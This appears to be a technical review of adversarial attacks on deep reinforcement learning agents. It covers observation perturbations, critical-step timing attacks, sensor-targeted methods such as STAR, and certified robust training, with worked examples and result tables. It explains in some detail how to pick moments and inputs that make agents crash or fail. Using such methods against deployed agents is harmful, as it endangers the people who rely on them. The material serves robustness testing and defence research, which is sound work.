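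The two best actions differed in preference by 0.11 at step 1355 and by only 0.001 at step 1414. A comparison of these gaps alone would wrongly identify step 1414 as the easier one to upset, by a factor of about a hundred. The gradient was also much smaller at step 1414, which offset the smaller gap, as the formula for the minimal perturbation would predict.

The change along the gradient was proportional to the gradient and therefore larger at step 1355, so Sui and colleagues also tested both steps with the same random noise. Again, the action changed only at step 1355. But the noise lowered the values at step 1414 by between 0.13 and 0.21, far more than the gap of 0.001, so a different draw of noise might well have changed the action there too. FI measures how far the value estimates move, not whether their order changes. If an error lowers all the estimates equally, FI can be high even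 though the agent acts as before.

### Which parts of the observation matter

A tester who knows which inputs carry the sensitivity can protect those sensors or remove inputs that the agent doesn't need. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, mapped this for Atari agents by setting one pixel at a time to zero. The map, called KMAP, gives each pixel the score

K = Q(o, a*) − Q(o, a′)

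where a* is the agent's usual action and a′ is the action it prefers once the pixel is zero. Both values come from the unaltered observation. If the agent rates its usual action at 10 and blanking a pixel makes it switch to one it rated at 7, the pixel scores 3. If the action stays the same, the pixel scores zero. The scores are then added up over many states.

In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen that its character can never enter. This sensitivity looks like an accident of training. In BankHeist, a sensitive patch covered the fuel gauge, which is relevant because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

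A second map, HMAP, measured how much the action probabilities changed when a pixel was blanked, whether or not the action itself changed. It showed almost equal sensitivity across the screen in all four games, so it was of little use for finding weak points.

Blanking can't reveal sensitivity in a pixel that is already black, and it misses pixels that matter only in combination. The single-pixel results in Breakout show that changing one pixel can be enough to change the action. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for attacks and defences, also notes that changing only some of the inputs can significantly affect decisions.

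### Directions shared across states and games

A perturbation computed for one state can also harm the agent in others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), Korkmaz computed a minimal perturbation in one randomly chosen state, then added it to every observation in a different game session. Random noise of the same magnitude did little harm. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the gap between the agent's normal score and the score it would get by always choosing the worst action.

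| Game | Elastic-net, same game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Elastic-net, from another game | Carlini–Wagner, from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76 | 12 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| RoadRunner | 96 | 65 | 82 | 92 | 3 |
| JamesBond | 61 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 4 |
| CrazyClimber | 98 | 96 | 99 | 4 | 5 |
| TimePilot | 52 | 23 | 31 | 2 | 3 |
| Pong | 100 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 5 |

With the elastic-net method, a pattern computed from a single state did considerable damage in every game, even when the state came from a different game. Carlini–Wagner patterns from another game did no more damage than random noise in three of the six games. The evidence that patterns work across states is therefore stronger than the evidence that they work across games.

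A fixed pattern can do more harm than one recomputed for each state. In JamesBond, recomputing the elastic-net pattern at every step caused only 10 per cent damage, compared with 61 per cent for the fixed pattern. The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the recomputed patterns pushed it towards different actions. Wu and colleagues also mention that constant attacks degraded an agent's performance more than frame-by-frame ones.

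Korkmaz added the same pattern to whatever the agent saw, and concludes that the networks learn similar fragile features from different games. Corsi and colleagues instead placed one wheeled robot in situations where another had failed, and the violations did not carry over from one network to another. Both results can hold because two networks can be vulnerable to the same direction of change in their observations and still switch to a wrong action in different situations.

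### Diagnosing a policy from many states

The 2024 diagnosis method looks for a shared direction without attacking the agent. Korkmaz computes the gradient of J in every state of ten episodes and then finds the single direction z, of length 1, that maximises

average of (z · gradient)²

The first principal component of the gradients is the direction in which they are collectively strongest. It has one number per pixel, so a tester can display it as an image. To compare two sets of runs, Korkmaz measures how much of the first set's sensitivity each set's direction captures, then divides the second direction's amount by the first's. A value of 1 means that both directions capture the same amount.

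| Game | Second set of normal runs | Carlini–Wagner attack | DeepFool attack | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

So a map made from normal runs can be a poor guide once the images are blurred or under attack. In Pong, it is a questionable guide even to other normal runs, where the fraction is only about half. A single direction is probably too simple to summarize that agent's weaknesses.

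### Does robust training remove the sensitivity or move it?

The obvious defence is to expose the agent to perturbations while it learns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews an early method that periodically adds perturbed observations to the agent's store of past experience. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) reports preliminary Pong results in which retraining on FGSM perturbations made agents more resilient to that attack.

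Resilience to one attack is no guarantee against a stronger one. Certified training instead uses mathematical bounds on everything that could happen within the budget. SA-DDQN, a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss based on

the largest value, over all permitted o′, of [highest Q(o′, a) among the other actions − Q(o′, a*)]

where a* is the preferred action for the true observation. A positive value means that some permitted error could make another action overtake it. With the bridge robot's logits in place of Q and a budget of 0.25, the value is 0.15 at Floor, 0.05 at Junction and −2.75 on Bridge. Training would therefore widen the preference at Floor and Junction. A second method, RADIAL (2021), computes upper and lower bounds on each action value by interval propagation and penalises overlaps, with a larger penalty where the actions differ more in value.

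The case for these methods is that they protect agents against perturbations within the budget they train for. In its developers' tests, SA-DDQN agents withstood a strong attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and a valid bound also rules out attacks within the budget that nobody has invented yet. The benefit can extend beyond that budget. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), blurring the screen in BankHeist cut an ordinary agent's performance by 98 per cent but an SA-DDQN agent's by only 0.3 per cent.

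Korkmaz nevertheless argues that robust training creates new sensitivities as it removes old ones. In the 2021 study of feature maps, some perturbations below 1/255 per pixel changed the agent's action, even though SA-DDQN is certified at that level. A correct certificate for a state rules out any such change, so either the certificate did not cover these states or one of the calculations was wrong. The study does not report a success rate, so it is unclear how common the weakness is.

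The same study compared how widely the sensitivity was spread. It divided the sum of the KMAP scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels matter equally and the others not at all, this ratio is √k, so its square gives an effective number of sensitive pixels. Out of 7,056 pixels, the figures are roughly:

| Game | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,890 | 420 |
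| BankHeist | 1,480 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,100 | 130 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The sensitive pixels were also in different places. In RoadRunner they formed a column instead of rows, and in Freeway they formed a regular grid instead of following the agent's path. These figures show where an agent is sensitive, not how sensitive it is, so an agent with four sensitive pixels could be safer overall than one with 2,480.

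The minimal perturbations also looked different. They were fine speckle for ordinary agents but smoother and broader for SA-DDQN agents, which suggests that SA-DDQN agents are vulnerable to changes such as brightness. When the 2023 paper tested this, brightness increases of 3.1 to 20 units almost completely destroyed a robustly trained agent's performance but barely affected an ordinary agent's.

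The rest of that paper's evidence only weakly supports its conclusion that ordinary training gives more robust policies. In BankHeist and Pong, the paper compared SA-DDQN, RADIAL and ordinarily trained agents under six changes to the observation, including rotations of up to three degrees and shifts of one or two pixels. Performance fell by at least 88 per cent in nearly every combination of game, training method and change. The clearest exception was blurring the screen in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN did far better.

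Perturbations computed for ordinary agents also damaged robustly trained ones. In the study of shared directions, patterns computed from an ordinary agent caused 40 per cent damage to an SA-DDQN agent in RoadRunner, 76 per cent in BankHeist and 100 per cent in Pong, while random noise caused 2 to 6 per cent. The study limited the pattern's Euclidean length rather than the change per pixel, so these results don't contradict the certificate. They show that some of the original sensitivity remained after robust training rather than moving elsewhere.

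The 2024 diagnosis found that the sensitivity of SA-DDQN agents was concentrated in different parts of the screen and, in RoadRunner and Freeway, jumped more sharply from one state to the next. Total sensitivity may still have fallen, because the plots use standardised gradients, which show only how unevenly the sensitivity was spread over time. When sensitivity jumps sharply between states, a tester who samples only a few can easily miss the most sensitive ones.

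It is also unclear how much of the movement in the sensitive pixels comes from robust training. Corsi and colleagues found that unsafe regions differ between ordinarily trained agents that differ only in their random seed. A fair comparison would measure how far the sensitive pixels move when an ordinary agent is retrained with a new seed, then check whether robust training moves them further.

The results support a limited version of Korkmaz's claim. Certified training reduces sensitivity to the errors it is designed for, but it leaves some of the old weaknesses and can make an agent more fragile to errors outside its budget, such as a brighter screen. These results come from a few Atari games and methods published in 2020 and 2021. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still listed attacks that transfer between training algorithms as a general weakness. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive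 Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* pursues guarantees on an agent's overall performance, which would allow some actions to change as long as the agent still did well enough.

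## States where a small change is also costly

The minimal perturbation measures how easily an error can change a policy's action, but the new action may be almost as good as the old one. To find out how much harm a faulty sensor can do, a tester has to consider both the size of the error and how much worse the new action is.

### The worst single error

The worst-case loss of a state is the most return that one error within the budget can cost the agent there:

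worst-case loss = Q(s, a*) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a that a permitted error can induce

Here a* is the policy's action when the observation is correct. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define the inducible actions as those the policy would choose for at least one observation within the budget. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the same idea in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They search for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest value in the true state, and train agents on it.

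In the bridge example, an error of up to 0.25 can make the robot turn at Floor and Junction but not on Bridge. The rank of each state is in brackets.

| State | Action-value gap | Minimal perturbation | Worst-case loss, budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 (third) | 0.1 (first) | 1 (second) |
| Bridge | 20 (first) | 3 (third) | 0 (third) |
| Junction | 10 (second) | 0.2 (second) | 10 (first) |

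Bridge ranks first by action-value gap because that measure does not account for how hard it is to cause a mistake, while Floor ranks first by minimal perturbation, which leaves out how much damage the mistake does. Junction ranks second on both measures, but it is the only state where an error of 0.25 does serious damage.

The ranking depends on the error budget. If errors never exceed 0.1, the worst-case loss is zero everywhere. With a budget between 0.1 and 0.2, only Floor has a loss. Once errors can exceed 3, the robot can fall off the bridge, and the worst-case loss equals the action-value gap in all three states. A tester who isn't sure how large the sensor errors will be should therefore calculate the loss for several budgets.

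With more than two actions, a state can have a large gap and a small minimal perturbation and still be fairly safe. Suppose keep is worth 10, slowing down is worth 9.5 and turning is worth −10. If an error of 0.1 makes the robot slow down but it takes an error of 2 to make it turn, the gap is 20 and the minimal perturbation is 0.1. The worst-case loss at a budget of 0.25 is only 0.5, because an error that small can make the robot slow down but not turn.

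Like true criticality, the worst-case loss misses states where the policy is already wrong. If the robot had learned to turn on Bridge, the loss there would be zero.

### Errors at every step

A faulty sensor may stay faulty for a whole run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this case with a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary to the ordinary process. In each state, the adversary can show the agent any observation from a permitted set. The agent acts on this observation, but the environment responds according to the true state.

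As with Nie and colleagues' adversary, finding the worst one for a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, but here the adversary chooses false observations instead of changes to the action. The agent's value under the worst adversary satisfies

W(s) = min E[r + γW(s′)], over all permitted observations o′, with the action drawn from π(· | o′)

In a small environment, a program can compute W by starting with zero for every state and applying this formula to every state repeatedly. As long as γ is below 1, W converges to the correct values.

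The bridge example always ends, so its returns can be calculated backwards from the last step. With a budget of 0.25 at every step, the robot turns at Junction and earns 0 instead of 10. On Bridge it still chooses keep, but this leads to Junction, so Bridge is also worth 0. At Floor it turns, which carries a 1-point penalty, and its return is −1. The losses are 11 at Floor and 10 at both Bridge and Junction.

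The whole loss on Bridge comes from the later error at Junction. These numbers are right for deciding whether the robot is safe to send out with a bad sensor, but the single-error losses of 1, 0 and 10 are more useful for choosing which decision to protect.

But the loss from a single error can understate damage that builds up. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes perturbations as compounding along a run, and an example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues shows how large the damage can become. The example has three states in a ring, S1, S2 and S3. The agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 point for moving on from S1, 1 point for each step it stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99.

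The best policy moves on from S1 and stays in the other two states. It earns a point at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now suppose the adversary can make any state look like any other to the agent. When the agent is in S1, the adversary shows it S2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1, so the agent moves on without a reward until it reaches S1, where it gets stuck. The policy's value falls from 100 to 0 in every state.

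A single error in the same example lowers the value by 1 point. The agent misses one reward and then acts as usual, for a value of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The worst-case loss for one step is therefore 1 in every state, a hundredth of the loss from repeated errors.

A policy that chooses at random, with equal probability, earns half a point per step on average and is worth 50. It takes no notice of its observations, so it is worth 50 with or without the adversary. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Here, none of the eight deterministic policies matches the random one in every state:

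| Policy, under the worst adversary | Value in S1 | Value in S2 | Value in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Any of the six others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best in every state either. A policy has a value of 100 in S2 and S3 only if it always stays there. To get any reward starting from S1, it must sometimes leave S1, but then the adversary can make it leave S2 by showing it S1 instead.

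This adversary is unusually powerful because its false observations can hide the true state completely. Under a realistic attack budget, an observation still rules out most states, and an agent with memory can rule out more. The agents that Venkatesh and colleagues tested keep a list of the true states that fit their history, then choose the action with the best worst-case value over that list. On two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from using this rule to choose actions when the agent was deployed. Agents that used it only to collect training data, and otherwise learned and acted as usual, did about as well under attack as standard agents.

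### A limit on the loss

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from repeated errors:

largest loss in any state ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

R_max is the size of the largest reward. D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause in any state. The change is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. D is 0 if no permitted false observation changes the probabilities, and 1 if one makes the policy choose only actions it would otherwise never choose in that state.

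In the three-state example, D is 0 for the random policy, and the formula correctly gives a loss of zero. D is 1 for the policy that is best without an adversary, so the formula gives an upper limit of 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. The actual loss is 100, the largest possible in that environment. The limit would be informative only if D were below about 0.005, meaning that no permitted error could shift more than half a percentage point of probability.

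A deterministic policy can meet that condition only if its action stays the same in every state, because its D is always 0 or 1. The formula also contains no action values, so the limit is the same whether an error switches the policy between two equally good actions or sends it off a bridge.

The limit is more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little under small errors. SA-DDQN, the training method Korkmaz examined, comes from this work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to PPO, a common algorithm that learns action probabilities. In a simulated humanoid task, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary agent's average reward from 5,271 to 884. For an agent trained with the extra penalty, the average reward fell only from 6,624 to 6,074.

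### Estimating the loss for a real network

With a large network, a tester has to search for damaging errors and may miss the worst ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO agents show how much the damage found depends on the search method. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. The error budget, on a standardised scale, is 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two tasks.

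| Task | No attack | Random noise | Value-network attack | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The first three attacks reduced the Walker2d agent's reward by at most 3 per cent, but Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80 per cent, so a tester who tried only the first three would have underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

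The value-network attack looks for a false observation to which the agent's value network assigns a low value. This is the wrong target because the network estimates the value of being in the false state, while the damage depends on what the induced action does in the true state.

Robust Sarsa addresses this by learning a new estimate of Q from runs of the fixed policy, then searching for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated Q in the true state. A penalty during learning stops the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would give the search misleading directions. Under the attack, the Hopper agent scored 779 points with the penalty and 2,757 without it, although the attack on the ordinary Humanoid agent was more effective without the penalty.

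Another approach is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary (2021)*. A trained adversary can plan ahead, for example by accepting a small loss now to steer the agent into a more vulnerable state. But training it takes many extra runs, and like SCRIM's adversary, it can miss dangers if poorly trained.

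Liang and colleagues calculate bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted errors and use them to list the actions an error might induce. They then train a second network, rather than an adversary, to estimate the policy's value if the agent takes the worst listed action at every step. The list may include actions that no real error could cause, so this method tends to overestimate the loss, whereas a search underestimates it. A tester who uses both gets a rough range, though inaccuracies in the second network can raise or lower its estimate.

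Liang and colleagues also point out that training a policy to keep its actions steady doesn't protect it if its route is dangerous. They give the example of two policies that both reach home, one of them by a path so close to a bomb that even a very small change of action can be fatal. Making the policy's actions less sensitive helps, but it is better for the policy to avoid places where mistakes do serious harm.

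### How few errors are enough

An adversary may also have to choose which steps to disturb, because frequent errors are easier to detect. Lin and colleagues formulated this in 2017 as minimising the agent's return with at most Γ perturbed steps. Because an episode of L steps has 2^L combinations of perturbed and unperturbed steps, they used a heuristic. Their "strategically timed" attack perturbs an observation only when the probability gap, their measure of a state's importance, exceeds a threshold.

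At each chosen step, Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method to make the agent take its least preferred action. They aimed to change each pixel by less than 0.007, or about two brightness levels. On average across five Atari games, perturbing 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as perturbing all of them. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 84 sent the paddle the wrong way and the agent missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

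The threshold rule fails in the bridge example. A threshold of 0.5 selects only Bridge, where a budget of 0.25 can't change the action, so the robot still earns 10 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.07 adds Junction, and the robot loses 10 points. Choosing the state with the largest worst-case loss would have found Junction immediately. The error at Junction alone does almost as much damage as errors at every step, which lose the robot 11 points.

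The rule probably worked in Atari because an adversary could make those agents take almost any action on almost any screen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a budget of one brightness step was enough to lower an ordinary Pong agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. When the budget hardly restricts the adversary, the worst-case loss is close to the action-value gap, so a strong preference is a reasonable guide to that loss. Preference is a less reliable guide for agents with robust training, because that training can make the action hardest to change in the states where the preference is strongest.

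Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose the steps by predicting the consequences of an error. Their "critical point" attack works as follows:

1. Train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Use it to predict where the agent will be a few steps later if nobody interferes.
3. Predict the same for every possible short sequence of wrong actions.
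4. If one of these sequences moves the agent far enough towards danger, perturb the observations to cause it. Otherwise, wait for the next step.

The attacker has to define danger separately for each task. In the driving game TORCS, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the road and tried 200 steering angles at each step, predicting three steps ahead. In Pong and Breakout, they used the distance between the paddle and the ball, weighted by the probability that the ball was about to get past. They also trained an adversary that chose when to attack and which wrong actions to induce, without a definition of danger. The table shows how many perturbed steps each method needed for a similar effect.

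| Game | Threshold rule | Critical point | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 80 | 1 | – |
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In four simulated robot tasks, the trained adversary needed one to five steps. In TORCS, one well-chosen error usually made the car crash or lose control. The damage in the two Atari games was smaller than it appears. In Pong, six steps made up 9 per cent of a run, so a run lasted about 67 steps, or roughly one rally. Two errors therefore lost the agent a point rather than a whole game.

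In TORCS, the threshold rule mostly selected a straight stretch of track, while the critical-point attack selected the approach to a corner, where the car was less stable. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent could earn more reward on the straight, so it strongly preferred some actions over others there, even though a mistake was easy to correct.

These counts measure how few wrong decisions are enough, which is not quite the same as worst-case loss. Sun and colleagues assumed they could induce any action and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. In the bridge example, their method would choose Bridge and use an error above 3. A fixed limit could rule out some of their best moments to attack and raise the number of steps needed.

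The agents in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about a policy trained today. Researchers still choose when to attack based on the consequences. *Less is More (2024)* argues that moments that could lead to a collision or a red-light violation are rare in driving, so training against attacks that ignore timing may do little for safety. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* estimates how much each perturbation will change the future return and uses the estimate to guide the network that generates the perturbations.

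### Choosing sensors with STAR

An adversary can also concentrate its perturbation budget on part of the observation. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a simulated wheeled robot in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot still reached its goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over its sensors, but it ran into hazards and failed when they concentrated the same budget on its forward-facing sensors.

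Their method, STAR, learns which inputs to target. At each step, a network called the mask separates important inputs from unimportant ones, and STAR perturbs the important ones more strongly. The policy's gradient determines the direction of each change. The mask is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when the agent loses reward, so it favours inputs whose perturbation reduces the agent's return over those whose perturbation only changes its action. Zhang, Duan and colleagues argue that attacks aimed only at changing the action are weaker because the agent can often do just as well with a different action.

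STAR was tested on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, with 20 episodes per method. The policy receives the robot's height, orientation, joint angles and speeds. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Best existing attack | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

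STAR lowered Aliengo's reward by 33.9 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for the best existing attack. For ANYmal, the drops were 37.4 and 31.5 per cent. The paper prints 45.4 per cent for STAR on ANYmal, but that figure is the loss divided by Aliengo's normal reward instead of ANYmal's. STAR's lead on ANYmal is clear, but rewards varied so much between episodes that its lead on Aliengo could partly be due to chance.

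The evidence for STAR comes from these experiments, not the accompanying theory. The paper derives conditions for a successful attack from the sum of the changes in the policy's action probabilities. That sum is always zero, because the probabilities add to 1 before and after the attack. The "necessary" condition is therefore always true, and the "sufficient" one holds only if the attack changes nothing.

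### Causing mistakes through another agent with ARCS

An attacker who can't touch the agent's sensors may still influence what they pick up. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking agent to make a victim agent fail using only the attacker's behaviour, such as how it moves in a sumo match or merges into traffic. In their method, ARCS, a language model writes the attacker's reward function and revises it over several rounds. The attacker then trains further on the victim's critical states.

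To find those states, ARCS trains a mask like StateMask's but with the opposite aim, which is to find a limited number of random replacements that lower the return as much as possible. Jiang and colleagues compared these with the same number of replacements at random steps:

| Environment | Failure rate, no replacements (%) | Random steps (%) | Critical steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 65 | 68 | 88 |
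| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52 | 57 | 79 |
| Kick-and-Defend | 48 | 51 | 83 |
| Motorway merge | 43 | 47 | 72 |
| Motorway exit | 39 | 45 | 70 |
| Motorway cut-in | 41 | 46 | 68 |

Replacing actions at random steps raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points, while replacing them at critical steps raised it by 23 to 35, so the steps the mask selected clearly matter. But the test forces the wrong action directly, so it doesn't show whether a small change in the victim agent's observations could cause the same mistake.

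ARCS gives the attacker extra training, with a bonus in critical states for changing the victim's next action a lot while changing its observation only a little. The extra training raised the attacker's success rate from 60 to 65 per cent in Sumo-Human, from 53 to 60 per cent in the motorway merge, and by 3 to 5 percentage points in the other four environments. Attackers trained with two older methods also improved, by 4 to 8 points.

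These gains are much smaller than the effect of forcing random actions in critical states. One likely reason is that the attacker can't choose the victim's action and has to provoke a mistake through its own movements. The gains are also measured against the same attacker before additional training, so some of the improvement may come from the longer training rather than the focus on critical states.

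## Mapping vulnerabilities before deployment: the CyberStrike study

The worst-case loss describes one state at a time, but before deploying a policy, a tester needs an overview of all its decisions and all the inputs it relies on. A vulnerability map provides this by recording how much harm perturbing each part of the observation causes at each step.

Suppose the bridge robot has a camera and a wheel sensor. A camera fault can lower its preference for keep by up to 0.25, and a wheel-sensor fault can lower it by up to 0.15. The map of lost return is:

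| State | Camera fault | Wheel-sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | 10 | 0 |

The average loss is 3.7 points for the camera and 0.3 for the wheel sensor, so the camera needs protection more. Nearly all of the camera's loss occurs at Junction, which can't be seen from the averages.

*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) builds a much larger map for agents that play CyberStrike, a hacking game the researchers wrote. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

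### The game and the agents

In CyberStrike, the agent controls four hackers who attack a network of eight computers, and it wins by disabling one target computer. Some computers defend others. If a hacker attacks a computer whose defender is still working, the defender strikes back and the hacker is out for the rest of the game. The agent doesn't know at first which computers defend which, but one hacker can eavesdrop to find a computer's defenders without risk.

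In the layout used for the experiments, computer R4 defends R3, R3 defends R2, and R2 is one of two computers defending the target. A good player discovers this chain and attacks R4 first, then R3, then R2.

The agent observes 100 numbers at each step. Of these, 36 describe the hackers and computers, such as whether each is still working. The other 64 record what the agent knows about which computer defends which. The agent then assigns each hacker to one of the eight computers or to none, which allows 9⁴ = 6,561 combined actions.

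Bissey and colleagues trained agents with DQN and with A2C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities and an estimate of the return. They trained each agent until it won 90 per cent of games at its final difficulty level, then froze its policy's weights.

### From 10,000 records to a million perturbations

The researchers ran the frozen policies and recorded 10,000 decisions. They made 5 per cent of the actions random to reach situations that the policies would not reach on their own. In a 20-step game, this gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one random action.

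They then tested the records as follows:

1. Take a recorded state and change one of the 100 numbers in the agent's observation, leaving the true state as it was.
2. Check whether the policy now picks a different action. If it doesn't, stop.
3. If it does, carry out the new action and let the policy play the rest of the game with correct observations.
4. Compare the result with that of the same game without the perturbation.

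The CyberStrike study chose the change by applying the fast gradient sign method to a single input, aiming for a particular wrong action. Any change of action led to a rollout, even if it was not the targeted one. Stopping at step 2 loses nothing here, because these networks have no memory.

With 100 inputs, 10,000 records give a million perturbations to try. If 300,000 of them change the action and ten steps remain on average, the rollouts would take about three million simulated steps, or more if the game is random and each rollout needs repeating. To save time, the researchers ran rollouts for only a sample of the perturbations, which included some from every group of interest.

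Each rollout contains only one perturbation, because combinations of perturbations are far more numerous. In a 20-step game, there are 2,000 ways to perturb one input at one step, but 1.9 million ways to perturb one input at each of two steps. The map therefore doesn't cover a sensor that stays broken, or errors that do harm only together.

### Measuring the effect on an outcome

Property impact is the effect of a perturbation on some chosen result of the episode:

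impact = E[P | false observation at step t] − E[P | true observation at step t]

P can be any quantity the tester can calculate at the end of the game, such as whether the agent won or how long it lasted. Bissey and colleagues mainly report the number of enemy computers still working, so a positive impact means the perturbation hurt the agent.

The choice of P can change the map completely. If P is 1 when the bridge robot falls off the bridge and 0 otherwise, every entry in the map is zero, although a camera fault at Junction still lowers the return by 10 points.

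Bissey and colleagues also suggest a cruder measure, which is 1 if the outcome differs between the two versions of the game and 0 if it doesn't. This can mislead when the game is random. If the agent wins 90 per cent of its games with or without the perturbation, the outcomes of two separate runs will differ 18 per cent of the time, even though the perturbation has no effect and the difference between the average outcomes is zero.

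Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) introduced property impact in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*. It measures how much the probability of a particular event changes when one input is perturbed at every step. In a taxi game, false readings of one input raised the probability that the taxi would keep driving without ever dropping off its passenger from 0 to 0.19, and the worst permitted readings of the same input raised it to 0.44. Their maps had one entry per input, and Bissey and colleagues added the time step.

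### Which perturbations are realistic?

A tester who may rewrite the whole observation can easily make a policy fail, but learns little about likely faults. Bissey and colleagues therefore set three rough conditions:

- **Feasibility:** the false observation must be a possible state of the game. An input that can only be 0 or 1, for instance, cannot become 0.3.
- **Realistic perturbation:** the change must affect only a known and preferably small set of inputs, as a faulty sensor might.
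- **Low severity:** averaged over the episode, the false readings should do little to change what an expert human would do. Seriously misleading readings must therefore be rare, but harmless ones can be frequent.

Suppose, for example, that a hacker has already disabled a computer. Whether that computer defends another no longer matters, so a false reading about this is harmless, and an expert would ignore it. If the false reading changes the policy's action, the tester has found a fault in the policy.

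Perturbing one input at one step satisfies the last two conditions. Feasibility needs extra rules for each game, and these may exclude some real faults. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) tested driving policies in the CARLA simulator by delaying either the camera image or data about the car's motion and planned route. Each delayed reading had been correct a moment earlier, but the combined inputs could describe a situation that never existed, such as an old view of the road paired with the car's present speed. A slow connection could cause this in a real car, but a strict feasibility rule would reject it.

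Xiong and Chang also allowed several delays in one run, up to a fixed budget. They trained an adversary to choose when to cause a delay and which data to hold back, rather than trying every combination. Against a driving policy trained with PPO, the adversary caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest rival method, with 17.8 per cent fewer attempts. This method finds serious failures efficiently but does not identify every vulnerability, since an input that the adversary rarely chooses may still be dangerous.

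### The most harmful inputs and steps

For one DQN agent, Bissey and colleagues ranked the inputs by how much perturbing them increased the average number of enemy computers left at the end. Eight of the ten most harmful inputs described the defence network. The researchers concluded that an attacker's best chance is to falsify the agent's information about the network's structure.

The count alone is weak evidence for this, because 64 of the 100 inputs describe the defence network. Ten inputs picked at random would include at least eight defence-network inputs about 23 per cent of the time.

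The top-ranked input records whether R3 defends R2. Its ranking is more convincing because the harm has a clear explanation. If a false reading hides R3's defense of R2, the agent may send a hacker against R2 while R3 can still strike back.

The effect also depended on timing. Perturbing this input at steps 0 and 1 helped the agent, reducing the average number of enemy computers left. From step 2 onwards it hurt the agent, most of all at steps 10 and 15. The perturbation may have helped early because the agent starts with no information about the links, so changing the entry from unknown to known would give it correct information that it would otherwise have to discover.

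The peaks at steps 10 and 15 could be partly due to chance. If games lasted 20 steps, 10,000 records would give about 500 per step, and only those where the action changed would lead to a rollout. A tester should check such peaks on new games before relying on them.

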